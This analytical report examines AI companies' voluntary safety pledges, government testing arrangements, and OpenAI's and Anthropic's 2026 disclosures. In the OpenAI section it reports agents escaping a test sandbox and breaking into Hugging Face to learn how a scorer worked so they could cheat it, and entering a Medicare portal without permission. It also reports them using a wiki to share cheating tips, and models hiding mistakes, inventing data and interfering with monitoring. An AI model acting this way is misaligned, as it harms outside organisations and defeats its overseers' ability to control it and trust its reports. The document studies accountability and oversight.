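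Stating the assumptions behind a decision, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI audits, would have helped in the Boeing case. If the training group had written that pilots needed no instruction on MCAS as long as it acted only in high-speed turns, the 2016 change would have given the group a clear reason to reconsider, provided that Boeing reported it. Stating assumptions would not have stopped Volkswagen, which was willing to lie about what it had built.

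An AI developer may likewise train a model further, connect it to new tools or let it work unsupervised for longer, all without changing the model's name. The team making such a change may not think it important. A government evaluator who last examined the model before these changes is in the same position as the FAA's training group in August 2016.

In December 2020 Congress required aircraft manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS, including later changes. The rule still relies on the company to recognise that a change is critical to safety and to describe it plainly. In 2013 Boeing's staff deliberately chose a description that made MCAS sound routine.

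## AI companies' voluntary pledges to governments since 2023

Unlike Volkswagen and Boeing, AI developers don't need official approval to release a product in the United States. When governments began to worry about the most capable models in 2023, they asked the companies for promises, and the companies have since made several rounds of them.

### What the companies promised in 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, agreed to eight commitments. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple in July 2024. The July 2023 text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, commits companies to red-team major new models, which means having people attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The tests were to cover biological, chemical and cyber risks, and whether a model could copy itself. The companies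 also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations, and to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and each other.

These promises require less than they first appear to. The promises on testing and reporting apply only to public releases, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for a year without breaking them. The text sets no deadline for a model's report and doesn't require a company to give the government any results before release. The only firm commitment on sharing information is to set up or join a forum.

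The scope is also unclear. The July text covers models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which could mean the best models of July 2023 or the best at the time of each release. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead compares a new model with the most advanced one that the same company has produced.

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Several developers published safety policies beforehand at its request, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that leading companies had agreed to let governments test their new models before release. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety policies by the following February. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model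 if it could not keep the risk below them. This promise goes further than the White House commitments because it covers development as well as release, but it lets each company choose its own thresholds.

### Scoring the companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company got a point if it had published enough to show that it had met the item's requirement. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and item. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. The evidence runs to the end of 2024.

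The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's business practices already suited the commitments better. If so, the scores are weak evidence of whether the pledges changed the companies' behaviour.

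| Promise | Signatories with public evidence of keeping it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 |
| Red-team for all the risks listed | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

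The companies did best on promises that were easy to keep. All of them report what their models can do, which also helps sell them. All of them also got the point for joining a forum, because they belonged to the same government-run consortium. For a regulator worried about upcoming capabilities, the most important item is sharing non-public information with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got that point, for agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

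Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Eleven companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but the individual scores they report fit 17%.

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish what they had done, and a company with good security has reason not to describe it. The scores may also be too high. Wang and colleagues used only what the companies had released, not leaks or press reports. A point is therefore often based on a company's public claim to keep its promise, which is itself an assurance. Companies could also earn points without doing much. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many because they made no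 models that produce either.

### What the safety policies commit companies to

Twelve companies published frontier safety policies after the Seoul summit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall without waiting for better science.

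Most of the twelve policies scored close to zero on looking for unknown risks. All of them scored below 25% on stating how much risk the company will accept, because they rely on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Seven scored zero on internal audit. Most of the companies said only that they "may consider" major decisions such as pausing development, or would make them "as appropriate". A regulator could not easily tell whether a company had broken such a policy.

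This study and the White House one measure different things. Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written, so a company would score well for an excellent policy it ignored and badly for careful practices it described vaguely.

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, sorted the clauses of OpenAI's April 2025 policy by whether they demand, request or merely allow an action. They found that the policy requests tests for a few risks and demands none. This result is partly due to their method, which counts even a firm rule as a request if nobody can enforce it. Almost no voluntary policy would meet that standard. Their other main finding, which is more specific to OpenAI, is that the chief executive can reject the advice of the company's safety group or decide without it, although a board committee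 oversees such decisions.

### Early access, late reports and a dropped pledge

The first public dispute over these promises concerned early access for Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. In April 2024, five months after Bletchley, the press reported that Google DeepMind had given the institute some access to models before release, but that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

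The British government seems to have understood the companies' promise as firmer than the companies did. The statement from the 2023 Bletchley summit gave governments a role in testing but did not specify which models they would get, or when. Anthropic gave the British AI Safety Institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and late that year the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But the companies could also stop providing access, as Anthropic reportedly did in September 2026.

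In 2025 some safety reports came late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, available to the public on 25 March and published the model's first safety report about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that reports came with general availability. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

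It is hard to say whether either company broke the White House commitments, because these set no deadline for a report and were ambiguous about which models they covered. But people were already using Gemini 2.5 Pro during those three weeks, so a regulator who relied on the report would have learned too late what the model could do.

Anthropic's change of policy in 2026 was more serious. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, the company promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. It dropped this promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it promised to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks from its models.

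Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace of development, and it would no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. It also said that tests were too imprecise to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, that no company could provide some of the strongest protections alone, and that governments had not acted as it had hoped.

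Critics replied that a promise to pause matters only when a company has much to lose by pausing, and that Anthropic had dropped its promise just as that became likely. Chris Painter of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Stelling and colleagues had warned in 2025 that companies which measure their own risk against their competitors' could all lower their standards together. Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's policy has a similar provision, which makes it easier to release a dangerous model if other developers have already released one.

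Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little. But it already had competitors in 2023, and an official could have asked then what it would do if they didn't pause. The pledge was probably sincere but was then overtaken by events, like the Soviet promise of 1959. Anthropic at least published its new policy, so governments knew they could no longer rely on the old one. Nobody will find out whether it would have kept the original promise, because it never announced that the conditions for a pause had been met.

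### The testing agreements of the US Center

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, it had announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. It signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. That autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

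*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by the Center's parent agency, NIST, reports more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give the Center versions with reduced or no safeguards, which makes the results much more informative because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be able to carry one out. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where officials can use knowledge of weapons that company staff lack.

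These tests meet only half of the definition of independent verification, because the developer doesn't control the Center but does decide which models to submit. The Next Web points out that no law requires evaluation before release and that the Center cannot delay or block a release. A company that found a dangerous ability in a model could legally release it without submitting it to the Center. The Next Web also says that companies can withdraw from the agreements at any time and that the Center has fewer than 200 staff.

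On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that added a second route for testing. Companies may give the government certain models for up to 30 days before release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, describes the order as a scaled-back version of one he rejected in May, hours before he was due to sign it. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* quotes a clause stating that the order does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

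The government uses a classified test of cyber capabilities to decide which models qualify. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch a mistake. The White House agreed on the details with leading companies in August but had still not published them on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

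Reporters have uncovered some of the content. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials told companies to submit models that were close to launch-ready and, according to a source familiar with the briefing, did not clearly define terms such as "national-security risk". The arrangement appears not to cover models whose weights anyone can download. Submission this late is a weakness for a regulator who wants early warning, because a company may already have used a nearly finished model internally for months. Employees would reportedly have only limited access to a model during its review, but that restricts internal deployment for at most 30 days, and only after the company has chosen to submit the model.

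### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The executives were the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

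The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord's text. Each company promises internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to stop the models from hacking other systems. An internal team and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" are each to check whether the controls work. Both are to report to a committee of independent directors, which is to make sure the company fixes any problems.

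The accord covers training, which the 2023 commitments on testing and reporting did not, and it brings in an outside auditor. But the auditor assesses only whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak safeguard works as designed. None of the four layers includes sending the findings to the government, and the promise to monitor capabilities doesn't include telling anyone about a dangerous one.

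Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set a common testing method or provide for a government-appointed auditor, so each company can choose its own. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements in the autumn with four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) and said the agreements supported its commitments under the accord.

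The companies and the administration set the first deadlines on 3 December 2026. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place by 31 December. Minimum standards for these controls would follow by 31 January 2027, and each company would "aim" for its board committee to have met by then to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) relays a description of the accord as "nonbinding", which applies to the deadlines too. But anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date, while most of the promises made in 2023 could not be checked this way.

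On 16 October 2026, three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI system takes significant uninstructed actions that break through its operator's controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want developers to share details of these incidents and of near misses. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that a near miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without becoming one. Near-miss reports could warn a regulator before any harm occurs, but they are also the easiest for a company to withhold, since no outsider will have noticed anything.

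### The case for voluntary pledges

Governments can obtain promises much faster than they can pass laws. The White House got its first commitments eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

Pledges have also given officials access to unreleased models, which no federal law requires companies to provide. The Center's own tests of these models are much better evidence than a system card. If the alternative in 2024 was no testing, the government was clearly better off with voluntary testing.

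Companies have kept some burdensome promises. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4, as its policy required, because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for helping people make weapons. The eight White House signatories that make audio or image models scored an average of 84% for labelling those models' output.

Legislators can also turn a written pledge into a duty. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a safety policy and allows fines of up to $1 million for breaking it. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* presents the White House commitments and the company's work with the Center as building blocks for national rules. The accord acknowledges that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", though Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces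 AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that this means "over time" and not immediately.

The Next Web is less generous about the companies' motives, describing the testing agreements as a way to ward off legislation. Both accounts can be true, because a company that expects a law may cooperate to shape or avoid it, and the regulator gets access either way. But the cooperation then depends on the threat of a law, and The Next Web argues that the Trump administration's preference for light regulation weakens that threat.

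Better drafting would help even without a law. Wang and colleagues recommend that each commitment state its goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it. They also recommend that companies publish an account of what they did, for example within six months. The officials who agreed the accord's timetable in December had the chance to require such an account. According to CNA's report on the timetable, board committees will review compliance, but the companies have not promised to publish the results.

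## OpenAI in 2026: a warning given early and incidents found late

OpenAI made most of these pledges, and its conduct in 2026 shows what a large developer disclosed when few laws required it to. In August it warned that an unreleased model might be dangerously good at hacking. But it was slow to discover, and sometimes slow to disclose, that its AI agents had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission that spring and summer. An agent is a model that carries out long tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser.

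### From High to Critical

OpenAI's frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for cyber capability, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a model counts as High if it can build working remote attacks on well-defended systems from previously unknown flaws, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy break-ins. A Critical model can find and exploit such flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal.

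In February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High. By then, it was already planning as though each new model could be High. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from tests it had run over the previous few days. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), and on 3 September it began releasing the model to selected customers as GPT-6 Astra.

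Outsiders therefore had 27 days' notice of the possible danger but only two days' notice of the firm rating. The longer period is close to the 30 days for which companies may give the government access to a model under Trump's order of June 2026. But in August outsiders could not tell how long they had before the general release. Even on 1 September OpenAI declined to give a specific date for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

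OpenAI gave no notice of Astra's internal use. When it issued its first warning, it also paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security rules, so some of that work had presumably been running under the old ones. OpenAI had only just obtained the test results, so it could hardly have announced them sooner, but it could have told officials earlier that a much stronger model was in training.

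On 7 August OpenAI also promised that "relevant government agencies" would test Astra, without naming them or setting a date. Its 1 September statement describes its own tests and mentions outside experts who tried to defeat the safeguards, but includes no government findings. An official who relied on the public statements would have had to take the company's word for the rating and the safeguards.

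### A warning that also sells

Admitting a danger made OpenAI's warning more credible, but the admission also partly served the company's interest. *Path to Astra* presents the model as a large advance on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The ability that makes Astra Critical also makes it useful to the many customers who want to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Restricting the strongest features to a small group of testers may even have made those features more desirable.

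On the other hand, OpenAI took precautions that slowed its own work. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release, paused some training for two weeks, and held back one large training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links this caution both to Astra and to a break-in by the company's agents in July. OpenAI also warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

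OpenAI also acknowledged a weakness in its best result. Astra scored 100% on a test of hacking skill, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material during training, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed software flaws. A company that wanted only publicity would probably have stopped at the perfect score. During the second test, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI said it was reporting them to the software's maintainers, who can check whether this part of the claim is true.

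*Path to Astra* also claims that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". This claim deserves less trust, and OpenAI's frankness about the danger is no reason to accept it. The judgement allowed OpenAI to start selling the model two days later. OpenAI supported it with tests of its own design. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time instead of doing its task, while Astra never did. In another, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden help with hacking, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one attempt in twelve, though OpenAI has further filters that may stop some of those.

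Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a newspaper report of 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Four weeks earlier OpenAI had singled out this quality when it called Astra its "most aligned model to date". Shelving a product weeks before its release is expensive, so the decision is fairly good evidence that OpenAI acts on its tests. But it also means that an official could not have inferred much about GPT-6.1 Astra from the previous model's good results.

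### Hugging Face and Medicare

The July break-in was at Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could hack, with some safeguards off, in a closed environment. The agents got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

According to a chronology OpenAI published on 26 August, one of its teams saw agents reach the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a similar test, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired the damage and resumed testing on 7 July, though the managers responsible for such incidents had not understood what the agents were doing. The main break-in took place from 11 to 13 July.

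Hugging Face noticed the break-in, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Another internal alarm on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and on 20 July it found Hugging Face login credentials among files its agents had stored. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked to have the credentials revoked and learned that they already had been. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day.

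The other case took longer to come to light. Before dawn on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), an agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read some non-public files. After the Hugging Face case, OpenAI began searching records of its past training and test runs. Its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on official emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November.

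On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff did not see the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after the email. A parliamentary hearing followed on 6 October.

The table includes three further cases, which outsiders helped to uncover.

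| Place | When the agents acted | When OpenAI knew | When those affected learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Noticed the break-in itself by 16 July; OpenAI admitted responsibility on 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, from the Australian government |
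| German programming wiki | About two months, into June | Weeks before September, according to Reuters | Moderators were deleting pages in June | By 7 September, from Reuters |
| US securities regulator and Census Bureau sites | No date given | During its review | No date given | 25 September, from OpenAI |
| US Education Department site | No date given | No date given | No date given | 25 September, from Transluce |

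In the Medicare case, OpenAI went up to 54 days without knowing what its agent had done, and then knew for at least 29 days without telling the Australian government. Better monitoring could shorten the first period, but the second was up to the company. It may have needed time to check the finding, since its review covered billions of runs and produced other cases. But OpenAI informed Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. Hugging Face, unlike the Australian government, had already announced a break-in and was investigating it, so OpenAI had much less to gain from waiting.

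Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained about the delay and ordered an investigation that would also examine why the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion. OpenAI replied that its models "took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence that they had accessed patient records.

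The harm was small. The files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describing the impact as "relatively minor". He also said that OpenAI's contacts with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal". That now looks too generous for one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data, according to the later Information Age account.

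### What OpenAI could have promised

On 28 July OpenAI (2026) updated its first statement on Hugging Face to say that, based on "our review to date", it had found no other activity of comparable severity or scale. The Medicare breach was by then nearly six weeks old, and OpenAI had probably not found it. The carefully worded claim is still true as far as anyone knows, since Sam Altman repeated in September that Hugging Face was the most severe event the company had seen. But the update gave Australian officials no reason to check the Medicare portal.

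If Australia had asked OpenAI on 28 July whether any of its agents had entered a government system without permission, an honest "no" would probably have been mistaken, because the company had not finished searching its records. On 20 August, the same answer would have been knowingly false if the security team had informed the person replying, and mistaken otherwise.

A more useful answer would have included which months of activity the company had examined, what kinds of behaviour it had looked for, and how many cases it had found. An official could then have judged how far to rely on a finding of "nothing so far", and asked again later.

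After the Hugging Face break-in, two American congressmen, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). That refusal was a reason to suspect that there were other similar cases.

Some of OpenAI's statements were accurate but incomplete. On 7 August it wrote that Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face". OpenAI repeated this in more detail in its technical report of 26 August, and added that on 19 July another unreleased model, from the same family as Astra, had gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems. It stressed that this was a distinct model with different later training, but anyone assessing Astra in early August would still have wanted to know about the incident.

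OpenAI also misread its agents' motives at first, saying in July that they had been looking for the test's solutions. It then asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. The reviewers found that the agents could already produce answers, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They could correct the company because it had given them about 1,300 transcripts containing the models' raw reasoning. But OpenAI set the terms of the review, and the review left out the attack on the company's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

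### What outsiders found

The agents used the German wiki as a message board to swap tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. Independent researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, and noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers took this as a sign that the company had found out and intervened.

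OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. According to Nolan's summary of the Reuters story, unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but did not say when it had learned of the activity. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI, but did not say when it had received it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while answering Europe, where the law may have required a report.

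On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used several US government websites in unexpected ways. They had read public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. OpenAI found no evidence that they had compromised either site. The agents had also reached public Census Bureau data with developer credentials they had found online, according to Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up*.

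On the same day, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported that an agent apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. The department found no sign of any effect on its website or databases, and OpenAI said it was reviewing the report (WVIA, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure*). *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) later gave Transluce's full findings. These include a second failed attempt, against Library and Archives Canada, and less serious probing of sites across the White House, several federal departments and five states. Transluce found no case in which agents had obtained non-public information, and it could not clearly attribute all of the activity to OpenAI.

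Transluce had no access to OpenAI and worked from records kept by public web services. According to Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia*, the earliest traces Transluce found date from 6 March, four months before the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders can investigate an agent that reaches the public internet because it leaves records on other people's computers, but they have no such records of an agent that misbehaves entirely within the company's own network.

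With two independent searches, a regulator could roughly estimate how many cases both had missed, which it could not do with only the company's list. As an invented example, suppose that OpenAI's review had found 20 cases and Transluce 10, with 5 on both lists. OpenAI would have found half of Transluce's cases. If it had also found half of all cases, the total would be 40, and both searches would have missed 15. This method assumes that the cases Transluce can see are neither easier nor harder for OpenAI to find than the rest, which is doubtful.

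### OpenAI's new reporting rules

After the Reuters story, OpenAI said it was "past time" for the industry to have standards for reporting such incidents, and that it was working with dozens of regulators around the world (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*). On 16 September it published its own standards in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Kobie (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* that the company admitted its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and too infrequent.

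Under the framework, any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams investigate it and decide whether to publish. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a little more investigation within twelve (Gulf News, *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). It set no fixed timetable for the most complex cases, and it says that the Hugging Face case would have been one of these (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). Complicated investigations take time, especially when they involve other organisations, but this leaves the incidents a government would most want to hear about without a deadline. Somebody at OpenAI also has to notice a case before anyone can flag it, so the targets would not have shortened the weeks in which the company did not know about the Medicare case.

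OpenAI published six reports with the framework, describing cases in which models had added unauthorised instructions to their own notes, hidden mistakes, invented missing data, or uploaded files so that they could cite them. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all six involved unreleased models or training runs, so outsiders would have had little chance of finding them. One case dated from October 2025, eleven months before OpenAI published it (The Indian Express, *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*).

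OpenAI warned against using the reports to judge how often its models misbehave. The warning is fair, but it leaves a regulator with a set of examples that OpenAI chose and no way to tell whether the problem is growing. OpenAI also said, in an accompanying statement more alarming than any of the six cases, that it did not believe the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep developing AI responsibly at full speed for much longer.

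By the autumn, OpenAI was finding problems faster, by its own account. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the Hugging Face records through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents got out, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI built the system after studying that incident. A real case in September is better evidence. The system detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how many cases the system missed.

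Disclosure also became quicker. According to Entrelíneas' *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI*, OpenAI's coding agents interfered with internal monitoring on 3 and 6 October, and OpenAI published both cases on 20 October, about two weeks later.

Other developers had also been slow to report incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission, that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported incidents months after the event, according to The Indian Express. Several of OpenAI's competitors came forward in the days and weeks after OpenAI did, according to WVIA. They may have started to search their records only then, or already known and found it easier to disclose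 the incidents once a rival had done so. Either way, a regulator who took their silence in June as a sign that nothing had happened would have been wrong.

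## Anthropic's statement on the speed of its research, checked by METR

Records could settle whether OpenAI's agents had broken into a system, but Anthropic's assurance was about a matter of degree. In August 2026 the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had just begun to study the same question inside Anthropic. In November it estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate.

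### Why a doubling matters

Anthropic's frontier safety policy has a capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI development. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where the company's AI lets it make two years of progress in one. The policy's wording, quoted in the LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information*, is "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". By the time it reaches this threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. In 2025, NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* described an earlier version of the policy, which also covered a model that could do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher.

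The danger is that a company whose AI does more of the research gets its next model sooner, and that model can do more of the work on its successor. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic said in June 2026, in *When AI builds itself*, that it had not reached this point but that recursive self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

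Faster research also makes every other assurance go out of date sooner. If the pace doubles, a dangerous capability that seemed a year away is six months away, and a regulator that inspects every six months misses as much progress between inspections as it used to miss in a year.

### What Anthropic told the public

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous risk report, published that February, and concluded that the company had not adequately supported its case on automated research. Anthropic had cited a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do the research alone.

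Other figures suggested that research was already moving much faster. Anthropic said in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued from this figure in July that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output, if a line of code was worth as much as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticized Anthropic for publishing a survey result on productivity without explaining what it had asked or how long people had spent answering.

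Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said AI assistance had made research significantly faster, but did not yet believe it was twice as fast as it would be without AI. Rodriguez reports that the company put the speed-up at "less than a factor of 2". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less conviction than before. Anthropic's best task-based tests had become too easy for its models, so they no longer revealed much about the models' limits.

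Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a separate measure that Anthropic released in September. By August, Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, with a person overseeing it. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured.

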